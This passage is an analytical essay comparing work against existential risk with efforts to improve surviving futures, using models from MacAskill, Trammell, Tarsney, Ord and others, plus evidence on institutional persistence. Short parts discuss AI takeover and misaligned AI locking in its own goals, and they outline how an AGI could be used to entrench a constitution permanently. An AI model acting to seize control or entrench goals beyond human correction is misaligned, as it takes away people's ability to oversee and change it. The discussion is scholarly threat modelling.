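MacAskill and Trammell prefer to compare equal percentages of each problem, as Cotton-Barratt's definition of scale requires. S is 20 points short of its maximum, so a 1 per cent cut in that shortfall adds 0.2 points, worth 0.002 × 0.1 = 0.0002. F is 90 points short, so a 1 per cent cut adds 0.9 points, worth 0.8 × 0.009 = 0.0072, or 36 times as much. According to Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), ending all existential risk this century would gain 2 per cent of the value of the best feasible future, while perfecting the futures in which we survive would gain 72 per cent. Raising F from 10 to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as ending the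 risk.

The general formula for the second comparison is

relative scale = S/(1 − S) × (1 − F)/F

MacAskill and Trammell give three pairs of estimates that they consider reasonable:

| S | F | Gain from cutting the shortfall in S by 1% | Gain from cutting the shortfall in F by 1% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 0.00175 | 0.00325 | 1.9 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.000025 | 0.009025 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.000001 | 0.009801 | 9,801 |

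(Both gains in the last row of their table are 100 times too large, but the ratio is right.) They lean towards the upper part of the range and settle on a ratio of about 100.

S and F both change from row to row in that table. Holding S at 80 per cent shows how much depends on F alone:

| F | 1% | 5% | 10% | 30% | 50% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio | 396 | 76 | 36 | 9.3 | 4 | 1 | 0.4 |

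*Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025) reports that MacAskill once put F below 1 per cent, then raised it to nearly 10, and now puts it between 5 and 10. With S at 80 per cent, that lowers the ratio from over 396 to between 36 and 76. A lower chance of survival also reduces the ratio. If S is only 10 per cent, as Greg Colbourn's estimate for a world without an AI moratorium would imply, and F is also 10 per cent, the two problems are equally large.

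The ratio also depends on where we draw the line between catastrophe and survival. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance of a future worth 0.1, a 10 per cent chance of a permanent dictatorship worth 0.01, and a 10 per cent chance of extinction. If we call the dictatorship a catastrophe and round its value to zero, S is 80 per cent, F is 10 per cent and the ratio is 36. But 0.01 is above MacAskill and Trammell's threshold, so on their definition the dictatorship counts as survival. S is then 90 per cent, F is 9 per cent and the ratio is 91, although the possible futures and their probabilities haven't changed. MacAskill (2025) concedes in *Better Futures* that this way of classifying AI takeovers and coups can be unintuitive, but he could not find a better one. A donor who takes a high ratio as a reason to stop funding work against coups may be abandoning one of the main ways to raise F.

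### What an F of 10 per cent means

The model defines value by gambles. An F of 10 per cent means that getting the average surviving future for certain is exactly as good as a 10 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction. It need not mean that life in the average surviving future is miserable. Anyone who thinks the gamble is clearly worse must believe that F is above 10 per cent. Someone who would want at least an even chance of the best future before choosing the gamble has an F of 50 per cent, which gives a ratio of 4.

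Most people would probably demand much better odds than one in ten. Moorhouse and MacAskill's *No Easy Eutopia* (Forethought, 2025) argues that this intuition is misleading, because only a narrow range of futures would be even half as good as the best feasible one, and a society could fall outside that range without anyone in it noticing. The common-sense utopia described earlier, with a hundred billion free and happy people, could still be far too small, even if its inhabitants had no complaints. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so if value grows in proportion to the resources put to good use, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of what was possible.

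Other mistakes would concern how people and other beings live. Digital minds could greatly outnumber biological people. If their owners could treat them like any other software, they might live much worse lives than they could have had. Giving each of them a vote might soon let them outvote humans and abandon whatever is distinctively valuable about human life. Disagreements about well-being could also become more important. Today, people who think only pleasure matters and people who also value knowledge and friendship agree that health and education are good. But a civilisation that could design minds from scratch would have to choose between creating beings in simple, unbroken bliss and beings with rich, striving lives. Whichever it chose, one of these theories would imply that it had lost nearly all the value it could have created.

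Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the effects of such issues multiply together. In their toy model, the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth 0.5^5, or about 0.03, while the best one in a thousand futures are worth at least 0.48. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an F of about 6.5 per cent. A future that does well on four factors is still worth little if the fifth is close to zero, just as a person with good friends, money and physical health can still be wretched because of severe depression.

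Nobody has evidence for the number of factors or for their independence. With only two factors, F would be about 26 per cent, and at 80 per cent survival the ratio would fall from 57 to 11. The factors might also be correlated, since a society that reasons well might get most of the issues right. If all five were perfectly correlated, F would be about 17 per cent and the ratio about 20. The loss would still be large in each case, but the ratio varies by a factor of five across these versions of the same basic model.

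Uncertainty about ethics widens the range further. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider someone who divides her confidence equally between three theories. On one, value has no upper limit and common-sense utopia is worth only 0.0001. On the other two, value has a ceiling and the same utopia is worth 0.8. The average is 0.53. They object that this method treats the gap between extinction and the best feasible future as the same size on every theory, so discovering that the universe was much bigger would make the unlimited theory count for almost nothing when comparing futures of ordinary size. They prefer methods that give that theory more influence, which lowers the average. But they admit that comparing value between theories is very difficult, and a reader who finds 0.53 sensible has no decisive reason to give it up.

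### Will people aim at a good future?

People might still reach a narrow moral target by aiming at it. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people will. Existing moral agreement is mostly about things like health and wealth, which are useful for almost any goal. They compare people's values to walkers who start from the same spot. The walkers are close together after ten metres, whatever direction each took, but may be very far apart after a hundred miles.

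Past moral progress is also limited evidence about future progress. Oppressed groups won much of that progress by organising and protesting, but chickens in factory farms cannot do that, and digital minds might be built to enjoy servitude and never complain. Wealth does not reliably make people generous either. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6 per cent of what their fortunes would earn at a 5 per cent return.

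Much better advice from AI might not solve the problem, because people have to want to follow it. If there are objective moral truths, most people may find them alien and ignore them or avoid learning them. If there are none, there is little reason to expect people who start with different values and ways of reflecting to agree on details such as which experiences are best. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore put more hope in compromise. If most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority wants as much total well-being as possible, the majority could take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to the minority, which would give both groups nearly everything they want.

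This works because the majority's wants are easy to satisfy. Two groups that each want as many galaxies as possible, for different purposes, have much less to offer each other unless they find a use that suits both. Threats are a more serious problem. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, she can threaten to mistreat them unless he gives her some of his resources. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the suffering may outweigh a great deal of good elsewhere.

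### Which of these losses are institutional?

Moorhouse and MacAskill name concentrated power as a major obstacle to compromise, since a small ruling group is less likely to include anyone with the right values. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* points out that compromises inevitably give more to those with more power. The result therefore depends largely on how power is divided beforehand, even if the parties want a fair bargain. Majority rule only partly solves this, because a majority could ban something it doesn't care about but that a minority considers the most valuable thing in the world.

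Institutions could prevent some of these losses, but each also has a part that depends on people's values:

| Source of loss | What institutions could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated power | Stop one person or a small group from taking control | The values of those who share power |
| No bargaining between value systems | Enforce agreements and punish threats | Groups that want the same resources for incompatible uses |
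| No standing for digital minds | Give them legal protection and representatives | Which systems have interests, and whether they should vote |
| First-come claims to space | Postpone claims or share them out | What to use the resources for |
| Mistakes about well-being or population size | Protect open debate and allow later correction | Which view is right, and whether people will act on it |

So institutional reform shouldn't be credited with the whole 72 per cent, and no one has estimated how much of the loss is due to institutions. The last row could account for most of it, and a fair, well-governed society could still fill its galaxies with the wrong kind of life.

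Even a small share could matter a great deal, though. Suppose one of the five factors in the toy model is purely institutional, and reform sets it to 1. The average value of the future then doubles, from about 0.03 to 0.06. That closes only about 3 per cent of the gap between the average and a perfect score, but if S is 80 per cent, it does four times as much good as ending existential risk, which would raise the value of the future by a quarter. However, setting the factor to 1 would mean solving concentrated power, or digital rights, completely and for as long as civilisation lasts. A more realistic reform might raise the factor's average from 0.50 to 0.51, which would increase the value of the future by 2 per cent, as much as raising S from 80 to 81.6 per cent.

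### Which worlds need saving?

Multiplying S by F can mislead if the two are related. MacAskill and Trammell argue that a world that needs rescuing from catastrophe is probably badly run in other respects too, so rescuing it may be worth less than the average F suggests. Trammell first made this argument in 2018. Their illustration uses two equally likely states of the world:

| | Well run | Badly run |
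|---|---|---|
| F | 19% | 1% |
| Risk of existential catastrophe | 2% | 38% |

The average F is 10 per cent and the average risk is 20 per cent. Suppose we learn that a catastrophe would have happened if we had not stepped in. The probability that our world is badly run then rises from 50 per cent to (0.5 × 0.38) ÷ 0.20 = 95 per cent. The expected F of the rescued world is therefore 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9 per cent, so preventing the catastrophe is worth about a fifth as much as it first seemed.

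The drop is slightly larger if F is the value of the future given survival, as the model defines it. Well-run worlds survive more often, so they make up 61 per cent of surviving worlds, and F starts at 12 per cent.

The value falls further the more strongly the danger is linked to bad government. If the risks were 10 and 30 per cent instead of 2 and 38, a rescued world would have an expected F of 5.5 per cent. An asteroid is equally likely to hit either kind of world, so deflecting one would be worth the full 10 per cent. The value should fall most for catastrophes with political causes, such as a war or a reckless race to build AI.

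For a technical reason, the worlds at greatest risk could even be the ones with the most valuable futures if they survive. MacAskill and Trammell note that we don't know how much an AI system could do with a given amount of computing power. If it could do far more than today's systems, AI takeover is more likely, but each unit of computing could also support more value. They think the argument from bad government, which points the other way, is stronger, but call this debatable.

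In their example, raising the chance of the well-run state by one percentage point adds 0.01 × (0.98 × 0.19 − 0.62 × 0.01) = 0.0018 to expected value. Preventing catastrophe in one more case out of a hundred adds 0.01 × 0.019 = 0.00019. Improving how the world is run does more than nine times as much good here because it raises both S and F. But "well run" here means only whatever makes both numbers high. If they are high because of something reform cannot change, such as how hard the technology is to control, better government would not bring the same gain.

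MacAskill and Trammell also reduce the value of human survival because others might take our place. They think that if only humans died out, another species would more likely than not eventually build a civilisation, though Andreas Mogensen doubted this in the Forum discussion. If nobody from Earth settled our part of the universe, they put the chance that aliens would at about 50 per cent. To see how aliens would affect F, suppose they would otherwise use half of the resources we could reach, just as well as we would, and that the two civilisations would split any resources both wanted. Our presence then displaces a quarter of the good that we would otherwise have counted as ours. But the size of this displacement depends on how well both civilisations use their resources, so with an initial F of 10 per cent, it subtracts 0.025 from the value of both the average future and the best one.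 F becomes 0.075 ÷ 0.975, or 7.7 per cent, and the ratio rises from 36 to 48.

### If creating happy people has no value

All these figures count the happy lives that extinction would prevent. The philosopher Michael Da Silva argues that the best explanations of why extinction is bad rely on this lost potential, and that large enough gains to the present generation could make up for it. If those future lives don't count, raising S is worth much less, as the earlier estimates that counted only existing people showed.

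If creating happy people has no value, the effect on F depends on why. One possible reason is that an outcome can be bad only if it is worse for some particular person. A new constitution changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations it changes who exists. If things go badly, the people alive then cannot complain that they would have been better off without it, because they would not have been born. On this view, neither S nor F matters much for the distant future, as long as later lives are worth living. The comparison then favours preventing catastrophe, because a catastrophe would kill people alive today.

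On another version, we have no reason to create people, but if some people will exist anyway, it is better for them to be happy, whoever they are. Most of the value of S then disappears while much of the value of F remains, so institutional reform looks much better by comparison.

Handfield, in *A good exit*, gives a different reason not to measure the value of survival by the number of future lives. He argues that the main reasons to prolong our species will come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations, and that impartial reasons will probably come to favour an earlier end. On this view, people alive today would still have a strong reason to avoid extinction, but that reason would not grow with each extra million years humanity might last.

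Even among people who value creating happy lives, the choice of theory can change the sign of F. Suppose one population has 10 billion people with a well-being of 10 each, and another has 100 billion people with a well-being of 2 each. On the total view, which adds up everyone's well-being, the second population is twice as good. A critical-level view subtracts a threshold from each person's well-being before adding. With a threshold of 3, the first population is worth 10 × 7 = 70 and the second is worth 100 × −1 = −100, which is worse than nobody existing.

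### If suffering counts for more

Risks of astronomical suffering fall under F in this model, because the value of a future full of misery is not close to zero. The more weight someone gives to suffering, the lower F becomes. Suppose the good things in an average surviving future are worth 0.12 and the bad things −0.02, so F is 10 per cent. MacAskill tentatively estimates that suffering should count for 4 to 10 times as much as happiness. At a weight of 4, F falls to 4 per cent and the ratio rises from 36 to 96. At a weight of 10, F is −8 per cent and the ratio is no longer meaningful, because helping humanity survive would make things worse in expectation.

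A suffering-focused view therefore strengthens the case for improving the future, especially by preventing its worst forms. Legal protection for digital minds and enforceable rules against threats would matter more than designing a utopia. MacAskill still suspects that creating very good futures is usually a higher priority than preventing terrible ones. He expects missed opportunities to be more common than deliberate horrors, and thinks ways to reduce the risk of vast suffering are hard to find.

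### If people should avoid risk on others' behalf

In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2022) accepts for the sake of argument that we should judge futures by their total happiness minus total misery, but he objects to choosing by expected value. Suppose a birdwatcher can either see 49 new species for certain or take an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The gamble has the higher expected number, but choosing the 49 seems reasonable.

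Pettigrew uses a decision theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak, which lets cautious people give more weight to worse outcomes. The theory applies a function, R, to probabilities. The best possible outcome, with probability p, gets a weight of R(p), and the worst, with probability q, gets a weight of 1 − R(1 − q). In an earlier draft, *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (2022), Pettigrew considers functions that raise probabilities to a power. At a power of 1.5, the birdwatcher would choose 36 species for certain over an even chance of 100.

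His model has four possible futures. A very happy billion years is worth 10^19 happy life-years and has a probability of one in 100,000. A miserable billion years is worth −10^19 and has a probability of one in 10 million. Extinction within a century has a probability of 1 per cent, and nearly all the remaining probability goes to mediocre or shorter futures. A charity that cuts the risk of extinction by one in 100,000 makes the other three futures proportionally more likely, which adds about a billion happy life-years in expectation.

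Raising the probabilities to the power of 1.5 reverses the result. The happy future's weight becomes (10^−5)^1.5, or about 3.2 × 10^−8, and the miserable future's weight becomes 1 − (1 − 10^−7)^1.5, or about 1.5 × 10^−7. The miserable future now has nearly five times the weight of the happy one despite being a hundred times less likely, and the mediocre futures are worth too little to make up the difference, so prolonging humanity counts as a harm. Pettigrew thinks many readers will see this conclusion as a reason to reject the moral theory that led to it, and he does not say we should accept it.

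The reversal depends on the happy future being extremely unlikely. If the happy future had a 10 per cent chance and the miserable one a 1 per cent chance, the same function would give them weights of 3.2 and 1.5 per cent, and survival would be worth prolonging, though a more cautious person could still disagree.

Pettigrew also argues that a bold donor should act cautiously when other people bear the risk. He imagines a climber who leads a roped group of eight towards a summit and must decide whether to go on, without asking the others. If three would turn back, he thinks she should turn back, even though most would go on. In *Risk, non-identity, and extinction* (2024), Kowalczyk and Venkatesh deny that we need to take other people's attitudes to risk into account. They also argue that the case for doing so is weaker when our choices determine which people will exist. Even someone with good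 reason to be significantly risk-averse, they argue, should not work to hasten extinction.

If Pettigrew is right, caution counts against work that only makes humanity last longer, but not against every attempt to improve the future. In his example of the worst outcome, a small oligarchy enslaves almost everyone else. A constitutional safeguard that made such a regime less likely, without making extinction more likely, would be worth more to a cautious donor than to one who maximizes expected value.

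## Do improvements to institutions last long enough to matter?

Many longtermists expect the effects of most reforms, including a constitutional safeguard against oligarchy, to "wash out", leaving the world much as it would have been without the reformers. A later government may repeal the law, officials may stop enforcing it, or other countries would have adopted it anyway. Greaves and Tarsney pointed out that extinction, by contrast, is permanent.

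Mogensen put this objection to MacAskill during the Forum's 2025 debate week. He added that survival would also be very stable if we live in a "time of perils", meaning that existential risk is high now but will later fall to a very low level and stay there. Values and institutions are not as stable unless some event locks them in, so he asked whether the case for improving the future depends on lock-in happening soon. In the *Existential Choices Symposium*, MacAskill answered that lock-in this century is "quite a bit more likely than extinction". Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction is at least as likely, though he hadn't thought about it much and said a lot depends on what counts as lock-in.

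### How much a fading reform is worth

Suppose a reform makes the world 1 per cent better, and half of the remaining effect disappears every hundred years. The benefit is 1 per cent at first, 0.5 per cent after a century and 0.25 per cent after two. Over all future time it adds up to

0.01 × 100 ÷ ln 2 ≈ 1.4

years' worth of everything good in the world today. It makes almost no difference whether humanity lasts for ten thousand years or a billion, because less than a thousandth of the effect is left after the first thousand years.

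Suppose there is also a 1 per cent chance that somebody makes the reform permanent, and that humanity lasts for a billion years at today's level of value. That chance is worth 0.01 × 0.01 × 10^9 = 100,000 years, about 70,000 times as much as the fading benefit. Even a one-in-seven-million chance would match the fading benefit.

On the same assumptions, a one-in-a-million cut in extinction risk is worth 1,000 years. It does about 700 times as much good as a reform that is sure to fade, but only a hundredth as much as a reform with a 1 per cent chance of becoming permanent.

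Slower fading doesn't help much. With a half-life of 1,000 years the reform is worth 14 years, and with a half-life of 10,000 years it is worth 144. The reform matters for the very distant future only if it has a real chance of being permanent. That chance must also be greater than the chance that reformers lock in a mistake that leaves the world 1 per cent worse, because the two cancel out if they are equally likely.

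### Events that cancel an effect

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney (2020) presents a more general model of how influence fades. He imagines an effort to put the world into some better state a thousand years from now. His examples of such a state include humanity's survival and just or rational political institutions. The effort makes a difference until a "nullifying event" occurs, after which it no longer matters whether the effort succeeded. Some nullifying events destroy the better state, as when a coup overturns a constitution. Others bring it about even if the effort failed, as when a country that rejected a reform adopts it a century later.

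If nullifying events happen at a rate of r per year, the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt). Let p be the amount by which the effort raises the probability of the better state, and v the extra value of being in that state for a year. If v stays constant, the expected value of the effort is

p × v ÷ r

The reform with a 100-year half-life has an r of about 0.7 per cent a year. With p = 1 and v = 0.01, the formula gives 1.4 years again.

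The rate matters far more if humanity spreads through space. A civilisation that expands at a steady speed in every direction controls a volume that grows with the cube of time, so v grows roughly as t³. The total is then proportional to 1/r⁴, and dividing r by ten multiplies the value of the effort by 10,000. (Tarsney's full model departs from this pattern where settlers leave the Milky Way, because stars are much scarcer outside it.)

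The published version, *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, compares spending $1 million on existential risk with spending it on vitamin A supplements, which would save about 333 lives. It deliberately makes the first option look weak by supposing that all of humanity, working on nothing else for a thousand years, could raise its chance of survival by only one percentage point. A million dollars buys two trillionths of that labour, so p is 2 × 10^−14. If humanity settles space at a tenth of the speed of light, the money still does more good on existential risk as long as nullifying events come less often than about once in 7,400 years. If humanity never leaves the solar system, they must come less often than once in 83 million years.

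Those thresholds are for survival, and a reform would have its own p, v and r. Tarsney expects r to be higher for institutions and values, because later generations can more easily undo such changes, or make them themselves if we don't. Suppose a nullifying event comes once in 100,000 years for survival and once in 10,000 years for a reform. To match work on survival, the reform must then be 10,000 times better in some other way in the spacefaring case, or ten times better if we stay on Earth.

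Nobody knows r, and this uncertainty favours long-term work because nearly all the expected value comes from the possibility that r is very low. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that humanity settles space and, if it does, a one-in-a-thousand chance that nullifying events come no more than once in a million years. The $1 million spent on existential risk then has at least 47 times the expected value of the supplements. But this advantage depends on a chance of only about 2 × 10^−20 that the money makes the difference in such a future. Tarsney is uneasy about basing choices on such tiny probabilities. The same worry applies to defending a reform by its slim chance of becoming permanent, though a 1 per cent chance would be far less extreme.

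Constant change doesn't by itself make the effects of an improvement fade. Tarsney gives the example of a society whose values get one step better or worse at random in each period. If we improve its values by one step today, their expected position is one step higher at every later date than it would otherwise have been. For that effect to fade, something must draw society back towards where it would have been without the improvement, such as competition between states. Limits on how good or bad values can get would also make the effect fade, because after enough random steps between those limits the starting point would no longer matter.

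If civilisations drift between good and bad forms of government, that is also a problem for people who prioritise survival. The value of a civilisation's survival then depends on how good it is on average over the long run, and Tarsney notes that this average could be close to zero. He doubts that it is, because the good and bad periods would have to balance almost exactly.

### Lasting changes and early arrivals

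In *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, Ord plots the value of humanity at each moment as a curve, so that the area under the curve is the total value of the future. He describes four simple ways to change the curve. In the formulas below, v₀ is the value per year now, v_τ the value per year at the end, v̄ the average, and τ the number of years humanity lasts. The last column gives an example in which τ is a million years, v₀ is 1, and both v̄ and v_τ are 10.

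| Change | What happens | Added value | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement | Every later stage arrives δt years sooner | (v_τ − v₀) × δt | One year sooner: 9 |
| Speed-up | Progress runs γ times as fast | (v_τ − v̄) × (1 − 1/γ) × τ | 1 per cent faster: 0 |
| Gain | Every year is better by a fixed amount, δv | δv × τ | 0.01 more each year: 10,000 |
| Enhancement | Every year is γ times as good | (γ − 1) × v̄ × τ | 1 per cent better: 100,000 |

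The formulas for advancements and speed-ups assume that humanity ends on a fixed date, for instance when the sun burns out. If faster progress also brings the end closer, because a dangerous technology arrives sooner, the one-year advancement loses 1 unit and the 1 per cent speed-up loses about 99,000. So an institution that only makes a society more inventive may do little for the distant future or harm it.

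An enhancement is closest to what institutional reformers hope for. Like a higher chance of survival, it multiplies the expected value of the whole future, so the two can be compared directly.

Ord suggests calling a change "lasting" if its effects persist for at least a tenth of humanity's future, which would be 100 million years if that future lasts a billion. He counts a change as a true enhancement only if it would never have happened otherwise, and he thinks many proposed enhancements fail this test. Farming was so likely to arise that people invented it independently in at least five parts of the world. Good institutions may also be likely to arise eventually. If a reform that improves the world by 1 per cent would have come 50 years later anyway, the reformers have added only half a year's worth of value.

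Work against extinction passes the test more easily, even though another species or aliens might replace us. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill suggests that if these replacements would do as well as humans, preventing human extinction might be worth about 75 per cent less than it first seems. That discount is large, but very small compared with the loss in value when a reform assumed to be permanent turns out to have a half-life of a century.

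### Evidence from history

The political scientists Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton found in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) that national constitutions written since 1789 had a life expectancy of about 19 years. If a constitution made the world 1 per cent better for 19 years and its effects ended when the country replaced it, the total benefit would equal about 0.19 years of the world's value without the improvement.

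But the effects may not end then. Countries often copy much of the old text into the new one, and economists have found signs that institutions can affect a place for centuries after they end. Melissa Dell compared districts just inside and just outside the boundary of the *mita*, a system of forced labour that Spain used to supply mines in Peru and Bolivia from 1573 to 1812. About two centuries after the *mita* ended, household consumption was around 25 per cent lower inside the boundary, and stunted growth in children was about 6 percentage points more common.

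Valerie Bockstette, Areendam Chanda and Louis Putterman built an index of how long each country's territory had been under some form of state, and found that countries with older states grew faster between 1960 and 1995. Carl-Johan Dalgaard and colleagues found that areas that had more Roman roads have more roads and economic activity today. The link disappears in regions where people gave up wheeled vehicles for more than a thousand years, so the roads seem to have mattered for as long as people had a reason to maintain and build on them.

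The economist Morgan Kelly thinks many such findings could be statistical accidents, because neighbouring places resemble each other. Suppose a study covers 100 districts, in ten clusters of ten nearly identical ones. It has about ten independent observations, but the usual formula counts 100. The t statistic, which measures how far a result stands out from chance, would then be √10 (about three) times too large, for example 6.3 instead of 2.

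To see how serious this is, Kelly (2019), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, created artificial maps in which values varied at random but were similar in nearby places. He then tested whether one map could "explain" another, unrelated map. The apparent evidence was often very strong, and he found significance levels that were wrong by several orders of magnitude. In most of the 27 published studies he examined, this kind of noise often fitted the data better than the historical variable did.

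Kelly's *Understanding Persistence* later applied three basic checks for broad geographical trends to 25 studies from leading journals. The estimated effects typically fell by more than half, and most of the well-known results were no longer statistically significant. His later paper, *Persistence, Randomization, and Spatial Noise*, proposes a general test of whether a historical variable predicts modern outcomes better than artificial noise with the same geographical pattern.

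Defenders can reply that a good historical study doesn't depend on one regression, since it may also use archives, show how an effect passed from one generation to the next, or compare close neighbours who share climate and soil. Kelly accepts some of this, saying in his slides, *Understanding persistence* (2020), that he isn't trying to disprove anyone's results, that the historical scholarship is mostly of high quality, and that a problem with one regression doesn't imply a problem with the others in the same paper. An effect that loses statistical significance may still be real, but it can no longer be distinguished from chance with the data.

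Even if all these studies are right, they give limited support to the case for reform. The *mita* shows that an institution can do lasting damage, but the officials who designed it did not intend its effect on children's height four centuries later. Reformers need effects that are both lasting and predictably good. With a half-life of a thousand years, longer than anything Dell's evidence could establish, a 1 per cent improvement would still be worth only 14 years.

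Lists of very old institutions, such as the Catholic Church or Iceland's parliament, are weaker evidence because they leave out the failures. If 10,000 institutions have a half-life of 100 years, about ten will still exist after a thousand years. Someone who studied only those ten might conclude that institutions are very durable. Survivors may well be sturdier than average, so an old institution could have better prospects than a new one. But reformers usually have to start a new one, and they can't know in advance whether it will last.

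### How advanced AI could stop the decay

MacAskill argues that history is a poor guide to what happens next. He compares civilisation to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins and then settles in one slot. The things that have kept institutions changing may themselves come to an end:

| What has ended institutions | What could prevent it |
|---|---|
| Rulers and founders die | Digital minds, or medicine that stops ageing |
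| New generations want something different | The power to choose the preferences of new beings |
| Officials reinterpret the rules | An AI that keeps the original understanding of them |
| Inventions upset the balance of power | A stage at which nothing major remains to invent |
| Rivals conquer the country | One dominant power, or defences that no attacker can break |

The most detailed argument is about the AI in the third row. In *AGI and lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could make it technologically feasible to preserve complex values perfectly, and that AGI-based institutions could then competently pursue those values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They call a feature of the world locked in once its likely long-run outcomes have become far fewer, so a society could keep changing within a narrow range of futures and still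 be locked in.

MacAskill describes how a dominant world power might use this technology to preserve a constitution:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as a goal.
2. It gives the AGI the means of enforcement, for instance by designing all military and police robots to obey the constitution.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single disaster can destroy them all.
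4. As the working copies learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they are still loyal.

He compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the US constitution means. Two countries could preserve a treaty in a similar way if each could verify that the other's military and police AI was loyal to the treaty.

Such a regime could start with an imperfect system. Leaders who are secure for 10 years might use that time to become secure for the next 20, then for the next 40, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Twenty-seven of these periods cover more than a billion years. If the regime has a 95 per cent chance of getting through each period, its chance of lasting the whole time is 0.95^27, or about 25 per cent. With an 80 per cent chance each time, it is only about 0.2 per cent. So the regime's yearly risk of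 failure has to keep halving, and its chance of getting through each period must be very high.

MacAskill argues that settling space could produce lock-in without a world government, because the first settlers' claims could become permanent if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack. Castles and trenches gave defenders only a temporary advantage, because attackers found new weapons. His argument requires defence to have the advantage once there is nothing important left to invent, and nobody knows whether it will.

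Some longtermists expect space settlement to make humanity's survival permanent, since no single disaster could reach every star. Millwood, a Forum user, points out that settlement might also make our ideas and social structures permanent. He accepts that someone could reasonably still treat extinction as a special case, but they would need to explain why distance protects a civilisation's existence and not its system of government. One possible explanation is that scattered settlements would survive while their laws and customs slowly diverged.

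If lock-in is coming, a reform only has to last long enough to influence what gets locked in. A reform whose effect has a half-life of 100 years would retain 81 per cent of that effect if lock-in came in 30 years, and 12.5 per cent if it came in 300. If countries replace constitutions at a steady rate and each lasts 19 years on average, about 21 per cent would still be in force after 30 years. MacAskill gives the example of the US constitution, which has kept some liberal values influential for over 250 years. If the United States led the development of superintelligence and built those values into AGI-enforced institutions, the founders would have shaped the very long-run future.

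A reform can also matter by preventing lock-in. Checks that stopped one person from seizing control of the first very powerful AI systems could do a great deal of good even if they collapsed 20 years later, provided the danger had passed by then. MacAskill thinks a global dictatorship would probably be worse than rule by an average person, because people who seize power are more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic.

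### Could anything last that long?

The most obvious difficulty is that concepts change even when the wording stays the same. Suppose a constitution gives every person a vote, and a citizen then makes a million digital copies of herself. The preserved AGI could rule consistently on whether each copy gets a vote, but the founders may never have considered the question, so the ruling could depend on an accident of wording or training. The institution would have survived, but no one could have predicted whether its effects would be good. Locking in a good process of reflection has the same problem. A process that can reach surprising conclusions is better at correcting its founders' mistakes, but its results are harder for them to foresee.

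Enforcers can also fail. Keeping several copies of an enforcer protects well against independent accidents. If ten copies each have a 1 per cent chance of destruction in a given year, the chance of losing all ten that year is 10^−20. But copies don't protect against a flaw they all share, and checking them against the original doesn't help if the original had the flaw. For an even chance of lasting a billion years, the risk of such a shared failure must stay below about seven in ten billion a year. Engineers have no experience of running anything nearly that reliable.

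Even so, lock-in could matter without lasting for a billion years. An AGI-enforced institution with a one-in-a-million chance of failure each year would last a million years on average. If the original reform had a 1 per cent chance of being locked in this way, that chance would be worth 0.01 × 0.01 × 10^6 = 100 years, still about 70 times as much as the fading benefit. But a one-in-a-million cut in extinction risk, worth 1,000 years in the same example, would do ten times as much good.

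The plan to preserve a constitution also depends on an AGI that reliably adopts the goal its makers intend. If alignment research fails, people can't use AGI to lock in good institutions, and a misaligned AI might lock in its own goals instead. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, admitted in *Weak point in "most important century"* that his discussion of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman have since made the technical case in much more detail, but they argue only that lock-in would be feasible, not that anyone would choose it. MacAskill points out that rulers have often tried to entrench themselves and their beliefs, and thinks they would have more reason to do so if they expected to live indefinitely. He expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the future could be, mostly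 through something other than human extinction or AI takeover.

That estimate is a personal judgement, as is Mogensen's feeling that extinction is at least as likely as lock-in. Resolving their disagreement would not be enough to value a reform, because its value also depends on its chance of changing what gets locked in. Suppose lock-in has a 20 per cent chance of happening this century, a reform has a one-in-10,000 chance of changing the result, and the changed result is 10 per cent better. The reform then improves the expected future by 0.2 × 0.0001 × 0.1, or two parts in a million, about as much as a two-in-a-million cut in existential risk. If lock-in were only 2 per cent likely, the benefit would be a tenth as large. But the one-in-10,000 figure could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand in either direction, and no historical study establishes what it should be.

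## Does keeping risk low depend on better institutions?

The comparison between a fading reform and a cut in extinction risk assumed that humanity would last a billion years after getting past the danger. That is extremely unlikely if every later century is as dangerous as this one. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that this is a problem for people who think existential risk is both very high and overwhelmingly important to reduce.

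He starts from a simple model that he takes from Ord. Every century of human existence is worth v, every century carries the same risk of extinction, r, and a century counts only if humanity survives it. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of the future is

v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r

If existential risk is 20 per cent a century, the future is worth four centuries like this one, compared with 999 if the risk is 0.1 per cent.

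Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later centuries alone. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Surviving it is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for the rest, which comes to v/r. The gain is therefore

fr × v/r = fv

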